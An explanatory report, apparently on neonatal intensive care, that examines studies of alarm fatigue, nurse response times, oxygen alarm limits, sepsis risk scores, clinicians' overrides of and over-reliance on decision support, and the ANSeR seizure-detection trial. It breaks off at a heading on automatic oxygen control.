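In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) put cameras in the rooms of ten babies in Veldhoven for a total of 99 days and captured 5,451 critical alarms. A nurse was typically already in the room for about a third of a baby's alarms. For the rest, a nurse came in within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. The median for those responses was 55 seconds, which understates the typical response time because it excludes slower responses.

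Most alarms were over long before a nurse could have arrived, which may help explain what looks like neglect. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted only 10 seconds and the typical slow-heart-rate alarm 6 seconds. Nurses also seemed to use judgement. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds that an alarm lasted, and were higher for babies with sepsis, a dying bowel or bleeding in the brain than for those with chronic lung disease.

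The researchers didn't test whether earlier alarms slowed later responses, and their data on individual babies are mixed. The baby with the most alarms (1,573) had by far the lowest odds of a response, which is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the baby with the second most (1,284) had above-average odds. The study also can't show how often nurses ignored an important alarm, because it defined an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse came within 90 seconds.

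Better tests have been done with older children. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed patients in a children's intensive care unit and on a general ward. They timed responses to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and compared patients who had had 0 to 29, 30 to 79, or at least 80 nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. Nurses responded more slowly as that number rose. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could nurses sensibly learning that a particular child's alarms were usually harmless.

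But a later, larger study by the same group, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found no association between response time and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The study covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were critical, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond to an alarm, but about one minute when it was critical.

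Response times did rise by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. At that rate, they would more than double over six hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience were among the fastest. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that years of exposure to unimportant alarms may matter more than exposure over the past two hours. That may be right, but nurses also get tired during a shift for other reasons, and experienced nurses may be better at recognising which alarms can wait.

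Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses in this study responded faster if they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. This suggests that nurses pay more attention to a patient whose alarms have mattered before. HealthExec instead reports a response time of 5.5 minutes when there had been no previous alarm and 10.7 minutes when there had been one. That would be strong evidence of fatigue, but HealthExec seems to have reversed the comparison.

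### What nurses report

Nurses' own accounts are weaker evidence of delay, because few people can know how slowly they responded to alarms they barely noticed. In Joshi and colleagues' survey of 56 nurses in Veldhoven, most said critical alarms were clinically relevant, and they didn't feel they received more alarms than they could handle. Only 23% said they went straight to the room. The researchers treat this as agreeing with the 26% response rate on video, although the survey figure is a share of nurses and the video figure is a share of alarms.

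Likos and Tanrıkulu (2026), in *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care*, surveyed 175 nurses at two hospitals in Türkiye, three quarters of whom worked with newborns. Their average alarm fatigue score was 15.5 out of 36. Nurses with higher scores were slightly more likely to blame missed care on poor communication or on shortages of staff or equipment (correlations of 0.21 to 0.27). Alarm fatigue accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in those answers.

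The survey doesn't show that alarm fatigue causes nurses to miss care. The researchers report correlations between alarm fatigue and the reasons nurses gave for missed care, but none with the amount of care missed. A nurse in an understaffed unit might well report both fatigue and a lack of staff. The list of missed tasks is also a poor fit for newborns, since it includes helping the child to walk, the task that most nurses said they never did.

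### Cutting alarms and checking for harm

Turning alarms off would also reduce their number, so a project has to check that babies are no worse off. *Reducing Alarm Fatigue in Two Neonatal Intensive Care Units* (2018) describes a project in Connecticut that lowered the low-oxygen limit for some babies, lengthened the delay before an alarm sounds and adjusted settings to postmenstrual age. Nonactionable oximeter alarms fell from 9 to 2 per patient-hour. The shares of time that babies spent at an SpO2 of 80% or below (4.3% on average) and above 95% didn't change. Staff counted the alarms by hand over only 158 hours, so the project could have missed a rare but serious delay in care.

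The Mayo Clinic's safety check was less informative. Babies spent 50% of their time in the target range both before and after the changes, but that figure doesn't show whether their oxygen saturation was too high or too low the rest of the time. The most likely harm from lowering the limit to 86% is more time between 86% and 89%. If time above 95% fell by the same amount, the overall figure would stay the same.

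Staff at the Mayo Clinic didn't report a clear improvement in safety either. Before the project, 37% said they had seen a delayed response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue, and afterwards 34% did (P = 0.64). This figure could hardly have fallen if staff were counting everything they had seen in their careers. The share who said parents had worried about slow responses fell from 51% to 32%.

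Fontana Stiglich and colleagues measured response times directly at a hospital in Buenos Aires. After an alarm management programme, the median response time fell from 35 seconds to 12, and the share of alarms that were nonactionable fell from 69% to 43%. The higher share of actionable alarms can't fully explain the faster responses, because after the programme nurses answered true and nonactionable alarms about equally fast. The before and after figures each come from 100 observations, made about 18 months apart, with the start of the Covid pandemic in between. The programme may have helped, but the study can't separate its effect from other changes in the unit.

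### Sending alarms to handsets

The single-room unit in Veldhoven later redesigned its whole system. *Optimisation of clinical workflow and monitor settings safely reduces alarms* (Varisco, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2021) compared the last three months of 2017, 2018 and 2019. In 2018 nurses had new handsets that showed the baby's heart rate and oxygen traces as well as the alarm. By late 2019 the unit had also retrained staff, told them to pause alarms before handling a baby, and doubled the delay for critical low-oxygen alarms to 20 seconds. It cut the averaging time from 10 seconds to 4, so by the researchers' calculation the total wait rose only from 20 seconds to 24.

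| Per baby per day | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical low-SpO2 alarms | 27.7 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| All critical alarms | 39.5 | 33.4 | 27.8 |
| All lower-priority alarms | 203.5 | 195.1 | 243.5 |
| Share of time at 80% or below | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Critical low-oxygen alarms fell by half, but about half of the drop came before the unit changed the delay. The total number of alarms rose because lower-priority ones became more common. Some of these were probably triggered by dips that would have set off a critical alarm under the old settings. Lower-priority alarms are quieter and don't go to the handsets, so nurses were still interrupted less.

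The most encouraging result is that the time babies spent with oxygen saturation at 80% or below fell from about 32 minutes a day to 20. A longer alarm delay can't raise a baby's oxygen, so something else must have caused the improvement. Varisco and colleagues suggest that seeing the traces helped nurses adjust the oxygen. The babies may also have been less ill in 2019, although their maturity was similar. The researchers didn't measure response times. Three of the ten worked for Philips, which made the monitors and the alarm software.

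Kalden and colleagues tested much longer delays in Rotterdam. Many lower-priority alarms reached the nurses' handsets only after about three minutes, and others never reached them. Critical low-oxygen alarms arrived immediately. The handsets received 84% fewer alarms than the monitors produced, and the number of critical drops in oxygen or heart rate didn't differ significantly from the number in an earlier period without handsets.

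That result doesn't show that a three-minute delay is safe. The beds were mostly in an open bay, and every original alarm still sounded at the central nursing station, so nurses could respond without waiting for the handset. The two periods also included only 54 and 47 babies, and very few had drops lasting more than three minutes. Of the 12 nurses who answered a survey, 11 felt they were missing important alarms on the handset, and only four would have dared to work in single rooms with those settings.

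*Minimising alarm pressure on a single room NICU* (Broer, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Leiden University Medical Centre reduced interruptions without delaying any alarm. Alarms originally stayed active on the handsets until someone accepted them, even if the baby had already recovered. The new system withdraws an alarm once the problem has resolved.

### What a longer delay costs

The 2016 Veldhoven data give a rough idea of the trade-off. Half the critical low-oxygen alarms stopped within 10 seconds, and a quarter lasted more than 23 seconds. Adding 10 seconds to the delay would therefore have removed about half of these alarms and postponed the rest by 10 seconds. Zwolle's rate with the longer delay was indeed less than half Veldhoven's.

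Most of the alarms that disappear would have stopped before a nurse could reach the room. But brief dips can be informative, because the breathing pauses that often cause them can become more frequent before a sepsis diagnosis. A nurse who no longer hears an alarm for brief dips has one less way to notice that a baby is doing poorly. A display of the number of dips each day could provide that information without the noise.

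The risk of postponing the remaining alarms depends on how long nurses take to arrive. With a 55-second response, a baby in Veldhoven would have been below the limit for at least 65 seconds before help came if the alarm was delayed by 10 seconds, and at least 75 if it was delayed by 20. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking drops of more than a minute with death or disability in babies born at 27 weeks or earlier. They also cite a study of babies small for their gestational age, in which frequent drops as short as 20 seconds in the first three days were associated with higher mortality. Neither association proves that the drops caused the harm, since sicker babies have more of them, but Joshi and colleagues reasonably suggest shorter delays for the most vulnerable babies.

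If fewer alarms make nurses respond more quickly, a longer delay could still get help to babies sooner. Adding 10 seconds of delay would do so if nurses then responded to the alarm more than 10 seconds faster. Response times in Buenos Aires improved by 23 seconds, but the evidence that alarm load causes slow responses is mixed, so a hospital can't assume it will see the same improvement. The projects in Connecticut, Minnesota, Veldhoven and Rotterdam tracked babies' oxygen but didn't report how quickly nurses arrived. A hospital that lengthens its delay should measure the full time from when a baby's oxygen crosses the limit to when someone reaches the bedside.

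## How clinicians use, ignore and overrule the systems

A nurse who doesn't come to an alarm may not have noticed it, may have judged that it could wait, or may be treating another baby. The term "override" is narrower and applies when a clinician doesn't follow something the software has recommended. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, a study of drug-safety warnings, counts an override when a doctor leaves an order unchanged despite a warning, or accepts the warning but prescribes the same drug again within 48 hours.

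A displayed score makes no recommendation. Moorman writes that the HeRO trial had "no alerts, alarms, thresholds, or mandated actions", so a doctor who saw a score of 5 and did nothing had not overridden anything. The Kaiser calculator does give advice, so the Dutch trial could measure how often doctors went against it.

| What staff do | Example | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look | Nobody checks the HeRO screen overnight | None, unless the software logs who viewed it |
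| Look and do nothing | A nurse reads a low-oxygen alarm on a handset and waits for it to stop | An unanswered alarm, the same as if nobody had looked |
| Act against advice | A doctor gives antibiotics that the calculator didn't recommend | A treatment order that conflicts with the advice |
| Silence an alarm | A nurse pauses the monitor while changing a baby's position | A pause with a time attached |
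| Change the limits | Someone raises the upper SpO2 limit from 93% to 98% | A new setting, which lasts until somebody changes it back |

A hospital that counts only orders that conflict with a system's advice will miss most of the times clinicians overrule it, such as when they pause an alarm or change its limits. Changed limits may matter most, because they can suppress alarms for days, whereas a pause ends within minutes.

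Silencing an alarm often means somebody is dealing with it. In the video study of ten babies in Veldhoven, Joshi and colleagues found that nurses paused 23% of the critical alarms that sounded while they were in the room, but only 7% of the others. Nurses were also less likely to come to a ventilator alarm than to a low-oxygen alarm, with odds about a third as high.

Some alarms go unanswered because of poor coordination between nurses, which better alarms wouldn't fix. The Veldhoven nurses said they responded more slowly when they were caring for another baby or preparing medicines, and that they didn't know whether a colleague had responded instead. About half wanted their alarms to pass to a colleague during these tasks, yet they rarely told that colleague when they were about to start one.

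### How staff in Virginia came to use the score

The best account of how neonatal staff respond to a sepsis score comes from the University of Virginia, where the HeRO score was invented. *Diffusing an Innovation* (Kitzmiller, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) analyses interviews with 22 doctors and nurses there, recorded in early 2012, nearly two years after the HeRO trial ended.

At first, staff largely ignored the score. One doctor in training said of the technology, "I won't use it just cause it's there." The unit had one HeRO screen for each group of six to nine beds, mounted centrally, while every other monitor was at the bedside. Staff had to walk over to it or stand on tiptoe to read it. They had heard a short talk about what the number meant but didn't know whether a rising score should change what they did.

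The research team and the unit's managers then added three routines:

- Nurses wrote down the score every four hours, alongside the vital signs.
- Nurses told a doctor or nurse practitioner if the score reached 2 or rose by 2.
- Fellows (doctors training as neonatologists) presented the trend, and what they had done about it, on morning rounds.

None of these required a test or a treatment. A nurse practitioner called the written record "a turning point", and staff came to think of the score as another vital sign. Junior doctors learned to interpret the score by listening to senior doctors reason aloud.

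Some staff also overreacted early on. A nurse practitioner recalled "doing a full blown workup" whenever the score was over 2, and thought many of these workups were unnecessary. At a score of 2, staff would have to evaluate about 80 babies to find one who would have proven sepsis within a day. With experience, staff learned to weigh the score against the baby's other signs.

Nurses used the score to confirm a suspicion and to decide when to raise it, and doctors came to expect the score as part of the nurse's case. That probably helped worried nurses when the score was high. It could also have weakened their case when the score was low, though the interviews don't show whether this happened.

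These routines complicate the usual description of the HeRO trial. The trial protocol set no threshold, but the Virginia unit had a notification rule with a threshold of 2, apparently during the trial. The trial there tested the screen together with a routine that made people look at it, so a hospital that installs only the screen might see less benefit. But any months in which staff ignored the score would have reduced the benefit the trial measured, so a hospital that uses the score regularly from the start might see more. The interviews don't show when the change happened or cover the other eight units, so nobody can tell which effect was larger.

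The interviews have other weaknesses. Staff who answered an email invitation at the inventors' own hospital were probably unusually interested in the score. Only seven of them had worked there when the trial began, almost eight years earlier. The interviews were meant to answer a different research question, and Kitzmiller and colleagues were the first to analyse them. None of the interviewees belonged to the research team, but Moorman, who has a financial interest in predictive monitoring, co-wrote the paper. The account of early neglect is still fairly believable, because it doesn't make the product look good.

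The Rotterdam guideline is looser than Virginia's. Doctors may consider blood tests when the score rises, so a doctor who orders none is still following the guideline. Kurul and colleagues don't report how many rises in the score led to a test, so their study can't show whether staff followed the guideline and it had little effect on deaths, or whether they often disregarded it.

### Alarm limits and oxygen targets in practice

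Each unit sets a target range for blood oxygen saturation (SpO2) and alarm limits around it, and nurses turn the oxygen up or down to keep the baby within the range. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a survey of 170 American units that found 43 different target ranges. Units most often set the lower alarm limit two points below the target range and the upper limit one point above it.

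According to *Thresholds for oximetry alarms and target range in the NICU*, nurses probably respond more to the alarms than to the prescribed range. If so, changing an alarm limit affects how much oxygen a baby gets as well as how often the alarm sounds.

*Compliance in oxygen saturation targeting in preterm infants* (Van Zanten, Tan and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 16 studies of what staff actually did. Two checked the alarm limits against the unit's policy.

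| Babies | Lower limit set correctly | Upper limit set correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 80 very preterm babies on extra oxygen (2007) | 91% | 23% |
| Babies in a trial of oxygen targets (2010) | 94% | 80% |
| Babies outside that trial (2010) | 87% | 29% |

In the 2007 study, the upper alarm limit was too high 76.5% of the time and too low 0.2% of the time. A high upper limit spares staff alarms that would prompt them to turn the oxygen down.

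A wish for fewer alarms can't be the whole explanation. Masabo and colleagues cite an estimate that moving the lower limit by two points can remove up to half of the alarms, yet staff mostly left it at the correct setting. They seem to have feared low oxygen much more than high oxygen. This is understandable because a baby with low oxygen can deteriorate within minutes, while the eye damage that high oxygen can cause appears weeks later.

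The 2010 study suggests that staff could follow the policy when they had a reason to. They set the upper limit correctly 80% of the time for babies in the trial, whose limits the researchers audited, and 29% of the time for the others. A gap of 51 points is hard to attribute to any other differences between the two groups.

Nurses who don't follow a policy on SpO2 limits aren't necessarily overruling it, because many don't know what the limits are. In a survey of 59 American units that van Zanten and colleagues describe, 1,957 nurses worked in units with a written policy, and only 37% of them could state its limits correctly.

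Responsibility for alarms is also often unclear or lies with someone away from the bedside. *Management of oxygen saturation monitoring in preterm newborns in the NICU*, a survey of 93 Italian units, found that a neonatologist was responsible for setting alarm limits in 84% of them and a nurse in 12%. More than a third allowed staff to disable alarms during nursing care or invasive procedures, and only 41% formally trained staff to respond to them. The units reported their own practices, and what happens at the bedside may be less strict.

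### What happens to the babies' oxygen

Babies on extra oxygen spend much of their time outside the target range for oxygen saturation, usually above it. One study in van Zanten and colleagues' review followed 84 babies in 14 units. Their saturation was within their unit's range 48% of the time, above it 36% and below it 16%. Time within range varied from 6% to 75%.

Workload seems to affect how well nurses keep babies' oxygen saturation on target. In a study of 14 babies, the share of time above the target rose from about half when the nurse had no other patient to 82% when the nurse had three. Part of this increase may be because units give the sickest babies their own nurse, and healthier babies reach high saturations more easily. But a study of 45 babies also found that very high readings were more common when a nurse had more than one baby.

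Nurses' responses to a sudden drop in oxygen also contribute to high oxygen levels. *Improving manual oxygen titration in preterm infants by training and guideline implementation* (Van Zanten, Pauws and colleagues, 2016) examined 186 episodes in Leiden in which a baby stopped breathing, its heart slowed and its SpO2 fell below 80%. Nurses typically raised the oxygen concentration from 25% to 44%, and in 73% of the episodes the baby's SpO2 then went above 95%. This supports the earlier suggestion that responses to low-oxygen alarms in Zwolle were causing some of the high-oxygen alarms there.

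The Leiden unit then trained every nurse in small groups, showed them the unit's results and introduced a step-by-step guideline for adjusting oxygen. Doctors also began checking each baby's spread of readings on daily rounds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time at SpO2 85–95% (the target) | 48% | 62% |
| Time above 95% | 44% | 31% |
| Time below 80% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Episodes followed by SpO2 above 95% | 73% | 64% |
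| Time above 95% after an episode (median) | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

Babies spent more time in the target range and no more time at dangerously low levels. The study compared 79 babies with 57 admitted the following year, so other changes could have contributed. Of two earlier studies of training alone in the 2015 review, one found no change and the other found that babies spent slightly less time in range afterwards. Leiden may have done better because staff saw their own results and somebody kept checking.

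An oxygen policy can be wrong, so departing from it isn't always a mistake. Several of the units in the review aimed for a saturation of 88% to 92%. Large trials later found that aiming for 91% to 95% reduced deaths, though it increased retinopathy of prematurity. A count of policy violations in those units would not distinguish between a nurse who let a baby settle at 93%, within the range later found to be safer for survival, and one who left a baby at 99%, above both ranges.

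### When staff trust the system too much

Clinicians can also make mistakes by trusting a system. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. There is little neonatal evidence on either. Researchers have measured how often sepsis scores are wrong, but they have rarely studied what neonatal staff do when a score is wrong.

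The full evaluations that Virginia staff ran for any score over 2 were at least partly errors of commission, but they can't have been typical of the whole trial. If a tenth of scores are above 2, a baby would have about three high-scoring days a month, and taking a culture on each would add three cultures a month. The actual increase in the trial was 0.2 a month, so staff must have let most high scores pass without a culture. Kurul and colleagues cite a less reassuring earlier study, in which babies with the heart rate monitor received an average of three more days of antibiotics than those without it.

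Errors of omission are harder to find, because nobody writes down that they skipped a test after seeing a low score. Moorman counts it as a benefit that low scores may have reassured doctors, and reports that practitioners also thought low scores had prevented some evaluations. But doctors will also be reassured by low scores that are wrong, and at Vanderbilt most babies with bloodstream infections had no recent high score.

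In the St. Louis test of POWS, 144 of the 191 evaluations were of babies with scores below the threshold of 2.9. If doctors had cancelled those evaluations, they would have spared 138 babies without sepsis a set of tests and missed 6 of the 21 with sepsis. This is hypothetical, because the researchers calculated the scores afterwards.

Staff soon learn from experience to doubt high scores, because these are usually false alarms. Experience wouldn't necessarily make them as careful with low scores. In St. Louis, 96% of low scores were followed by no sepsis diagnosis, so staff who could see them would learn to trust them. In babies of 36 weeks or more, a low score gave almost no information, and the figure was still 95% only because sepsis was uncommon.

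Direct evidence that experts follow wrong advice comes from outside neonatal care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

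Those numbers can't be carried over to a NICU. The radiologists were reading images in an experiment and had no patient to go back and examine, while a nurse can look at the baby again an hour later. The suggestions also named a specific answer, which a sepsis score doesn't. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that seniority protects against the problem. Experienced neonatologists might resist a wrong score better than the radiologists resisted wrong suggestions, but someone would have to test that.

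Overall deaths fell in the HeRO trial, which is the most useful evidence that low scores don't often lead staff to miss treatable infections in newborns. If such misses were common, deaths should have risen or at least not fallen. The trial included only babies of very low birth weight, though, and it can't rule out that false reassurance caused some deaths while early detection prevented more.

### What clinicians and parents want from a warning

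Clinicians want to know why a risk estimate is rising, according to Moorman. They can't learn this from the HRC index, because surgery, eye drops and sepsis can all produce the same number. A doctor who can see what changed is more likely to recognise a false alarm.

Showing a model's workings can also expose its faults. *Refining a Machine Learning Model for Predicting Infant Sepsis* (2025) describes how a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia built rough mock-ups of a sepsis display with real patients' data to test the design, and saw outputs that looked wrong. The team compared these outputs with what 31 NICU clinicians had said in interviews about their experience of sepsis, then went through patient charts and the model's code. They found unsuitable inputs, inputs with implausible weights, and predictions that were unstable over time, and made 41 changes to the model.

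A clinician who dismisses a warning may have spotted a fault in the software. If the hospital records only the dismissal, the developers will never hear about the fault.

Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues (2026), in *Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, held three online discussions with 18 Dutch parents whose babies had been in intensive care. The parents mostly favoured sepsis warnings, which they hoped would lead to earlier treatment and fewer unnecessary antibiotics, but they worried about who would be believed. They were warier of predictions about disability years later, which one parent said could create "a living loss" over something that might never happen.

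Several parents feared a "tug-of-war" in which doctors would trust the software over them. One described recognising a child's pneumonia by instinct while the monitors gave no alarm. Researchers have barely measured this kind of false reassurance. First-time parents worried that they would stop trusting their own judgement. Others hoped a high score would support them when doctors thought they were too anxious.

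Most parents wanted to know whether the hospital was using AI and what it predicted. Some wanted to be told on admission, and others only once a prediction had affected a decision. *Health Care Professionals' and Parents' Perspectives on the Use of AI* (Racine, Chow and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mix of support for the technology and concern about accuracy and over-reliance among clinicians and parents asked about AI for monitoring babies' pain.

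The Dutch parents might be less enthusiastic about a sepsis tool if they learned that even the highest HRC index is wrong about 22 times in 23. Many expected the tool to give them more certainty. The researchers had explained how such a model works, but deliberately didn't set out its benefits or risks. The study also included only 18 parents, of whom 16 were women and half had a master's degree.

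### Judging whether an override was right

Hospitals already have a method for reviewing overrides of drug warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, explains that reviewers agree in advance on acceptable reasons, such as the patient having already tolerated the drug. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists then check the patient's chart to confirm whether the stated reason holds. It also helps to judge the warning separately from the response, because a doctor can be right to reject a reasonable warning, such as a rise in the HRC index in a baby who had eye drops an hour earlier.

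This is harder for sepsis because the chart often doesn't make clear whether the baby was infected, and the specialists in Bury and colleagues' study disagreed about this. Records from the days after a decision can also bias the review, because a reviewer who knows that a baby died of sepsis will find it hard to accept that waiting was reasonable. Reviewers should therefore first judge the decision using only what staff knew at the time, and then use the full record to decide whether the baby had sepsis.

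The outcome of a single override is very weak evidence. Suppose a hospital tells staff to take a blood culture from any baby whose HRC index reaches 4, and 500 babies reach it over several years. About 12 of them will have a proven case of sepsis within a day.

| | Babies | Sepsis within a day | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors took a culture | 300 | 10 | 3.3% |
| Doctors declined | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |

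In this invented example, the baby turned out not to have sepsis in 198 of the doctors' 200 refusals. About 195 would have looked right even if the doctors had refused at random, so the useful comparison is between the two rates. The doctors seem to have picked out babies at lower risk, though a split at least this favourable would happen by chance about one time in 12.

Whether the clinicians were right to refuse also depends on how many unnecessary cultures the unit will accept. If it would accept 50 for each case caught a day sooner, as in the earlier example of bedside examinations, a culture is justified only when the risk of sepsis is at least about 2%. The risk among the 200 babies was 1%, so refusing was the right policy, even though two of them had sepsis.

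Real data would be messier. Doctors took no culture from the babies in the second row, so some infections there could go unrecorded or appear only after the day was over. Treatment also changes the outcome. If a warning is correct and staff give antibiotics before the baby looks ill, the baby may never become ill, and a weak or contaminated blood sample can leave the culture inconclusive. A reviewer could then classify the warning as false because early treatment prevented the illness.

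Comparing how the babies fared afterwards doesn't show whether doctors were right to reject a warning, because they mostly reject warnings about babies who look well, and those babies would do better whatever anyone decided. To find out whether following the advice helps, a hospital would have to randomise it, for example by giving it for some babies and withholding it for others with the same score. That would test the advice as a whole, but it wouldn't show whether a particular doctor was right about a particular baby.

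### What a unit should record

A unit that wants to learn from its overrides needs to collect the following:

- **What staff could see.** The score or alarm as displayed, with the time, and whether anyone opened the screen.
- **The settings in force.** Alarm limits and delays, taken automatically from the monitor. McCauley and colleagues' team checked the limits at the bedside at the start of randomly chosen shifts, which is a cheap alternative.
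- **The response.** Who was told, when somebody reached the baby, and what they did, with "examined, no tests needed" as a separate entry from no response.
- **The reason, before the result is known.** In the Dutch calculator trial, the reason was missing for most departures from the protocol.
- **What happened to every baby.** Cultures, days of antibiotics, breathing support and deaths over the same fixed period, including for babies whom nobody tested.
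- **Infections after low scores.** For each proven case, the scores over the previous two days and whether anyone had raised a concern and then dropped it. Parents' concerns belong here too.
- **Workload.** The number of babies each nurse had at the time.

A unit measuring staff responses should collect most of the data from the equipment, because handwritten notes depend on those same busy staff. *Under-recognition of alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* (2013) reports that doctors usually base treatment for breathing pauses on nurses' notes of alarms, and aimed to check those notes against video and sensor recordings.

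Only staff can explain why they overrode the system, but requiring a reason every time could make their answers less reliable. *Deciding with the machine* describes how, after dozens of false alarms, people start to dismiss alerts by reflex. Staff would probably fill in a compulsory box for reasons by reflex too, choosing whichever option is quickest. A unit might learn more by picking a few overrides at random each week and asking the staff involved about them the same day.

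## Systems that do more of the work: seizure alerts and automatic oxygen control

Staff must decide what a sepsis score means and how to respond. Two other systems in neonatal units do more of the work. Seizure-detection software analyzes recordings of brain activity that few people on the ward can interpret, and sounds an alarm when it finds a seizure. Automatic oxygen control adjusts a baby's oxygen by itself, around the clock.

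### Seizures that nobody can see

Seizures in newborns often follow a shortage of oxygen around birth, a stroke or meningitis. Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, explain that most of these seizures cause no visible signs and appear only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a baby does move during a seizure, the movements can look ordinary, and drugs can stop them while the seizure continues. A nurse can therefore miss seizures, and a doctor may treat harmless movements with drugs that have risks.

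Many neonatologists use amplitude-integrated EEG, a simplified version they can read without a specialist. In a pilot study described by Pavel and colleagues, it missed 103 of 426 seizures because it used too few electrodes. Full EEG finds more seizures, but someone has to attach the electrodes and someone else has to interpret the recording, at any hour. *Updated recommendations for the design of therapeutic trials for neonatal seizures* notes that many large referral hospitals can't offer this around the clock. According to *Neonatal status epilepticus*, only a few highly specialised centres record EEG for a day or more, and doctors elsewhere often base treatment on the simplified version or on how the baby looks.

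Judging by appearance has some value. *Anti-Seizure Medication Use Before Electroencephalography in Infants* reports that doctors in one hospital network often started drugs before any EEG, and that most of the later EEGs supported their suspicion. But those babies looked as if they were having seizures, so the finding doesn't show how many seizures doctors missed in babies who lay still.

### The ANSeR trial

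Pavel and colleagues tested the Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure Recognition (ANSeR) in eight units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. The babies had a postmenstrual age of 36 to 44 weeks and either had suspected seizures or were at high risk of them, so the trial doesn't cover very premature babies.

All the babies had continuous EEG at the bedside. For a randomly chosen half, a laptop also displayed the algorithm's estimated probability of a seizure and sounded an alarm when it passed 0.5. Staff recorded every hour whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts who didn't know the baby's group later read each recording. Experts often disagree about seizures shorter than 30 seconds, so the researchers counted a seizure only if the two experts' markings overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

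| | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff recognised | 26 of 32 (81%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff thought had them | 15 of 96 (16%) | 10 of 92 (11%) |
| Hours with seizures that staff recognised | 177 of 268 (66%) | 177 of 391 (45%) |
| Babies with seizures who got a drug when no seizure was occurring | 12 of 32 (38%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |
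| Babies without seizures who got a drug | 10 of 96 (10%) | 4 of 92 (4%) |

The study mainly measured whether the algorithm helped staff recognise the babies who had seizures and the hours in which seizures occurred. It didn't help them recognise the babies. Staff using ordinary EEG without the algorithm already recognised nearly nine in ten, slightly more than staff with it, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

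Staff using the algorithm missed six babies who had seizures. The alarm did not sound for two of them. It apparently sounded for the other four, but staff neither recorded a seizure nor gave a drug, probably because the seizures were short.

The result for seizure hours was better. Staff with the algorithm recognised a larger share, by 20.8 percentage points (interval 3.6 to 37.1), although the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 25 points. Staff recognised 177 hours in each group, but the percentages differ because babies without the algorithm had 123 more seizure hours. A few babies with many seizures can therefore change the result a lot, which partly explains why the interval is so wide.

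Recognising more seizure hours should matter, because babies who spend longer in seizures tend to have worse developmental outcomes. But the trial didn't show that babies monitored with the algorithm spent less time in seizures. Their median total was 32 minutes, compared with 47 for the others, and that difference could be due to chance. The protocol gave no instructions about treatment, so staff could recognise a seizure and still wait to treat it.

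The algorithm seemed most useful at weekends, when staff recognised 73% of seizure hours with it and 37% without it. Pavel and colleagues suggest this was because specialists were less available then. If so, the algorithm should also have helped more at night than by day, but its benefit was about the same. The weekend figures come from only 23 babies, and the researchers made the comparison after the trial, so the finding needs confirmation.

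### Drugs for seizures that weren't there

Pavel and colleagues conclude that the algorithm didn't lead to unnecessary drug treatment. In their summary, they support this with the figures for babies who had seizures, 38% and 32%. The figures for babies without seizures are less reassuring. Ten of those monitored with the algorithm got a seizure drug, compared with four of the others, a difference of 6.1 points (interval −0.3 to 13.5). That could be chance, but the interval only just includes zero. If the difference is real, one extra baby in every 16 without seizures got a drug unnecessarily.

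The researchers had already chosen a cautious alarm threshold of 0.5 because they feared that too many false alarms would make staff lose confidence in the alarm and silence it. In earlier tests, that threshold detected 53% of seizures with about one false alarm a day, while 0.3 detected 75% with about nine. A hospital without EEG specialists might want the lower threshold to catch more seizures, but its staff would also find it harder to tell when the alarm was wrong.

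That is the main difficulty in applying the trial's result to other hospitals. Pavel and colleagues expect the algorithm to help more in less experienced units, where staff miss more seizures. They may be right, but every hospital in the trial had people who could start an EEG, maintain a good recording and check an alarm against it. Even with that experience, 39% of the seizure hours that staff recorded in the algorithm group contained no seizure that both experts confirmed, about the same as the 37% in the group without it.

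*Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, a 2024 review, lists ANSeR as the only multicentre randomised trial of automatic seizure detection in newborns, but hospitals can now buy such software. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that in November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an algorithm from the company Ceribell for patients of all ages, including premature babies. EEG data from more than 700 patients supported the clearance. Such recordings can be used to test whether an algorithm finds seizures, but not whether its alarms improve treatment.

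### How automatic oxygen control works

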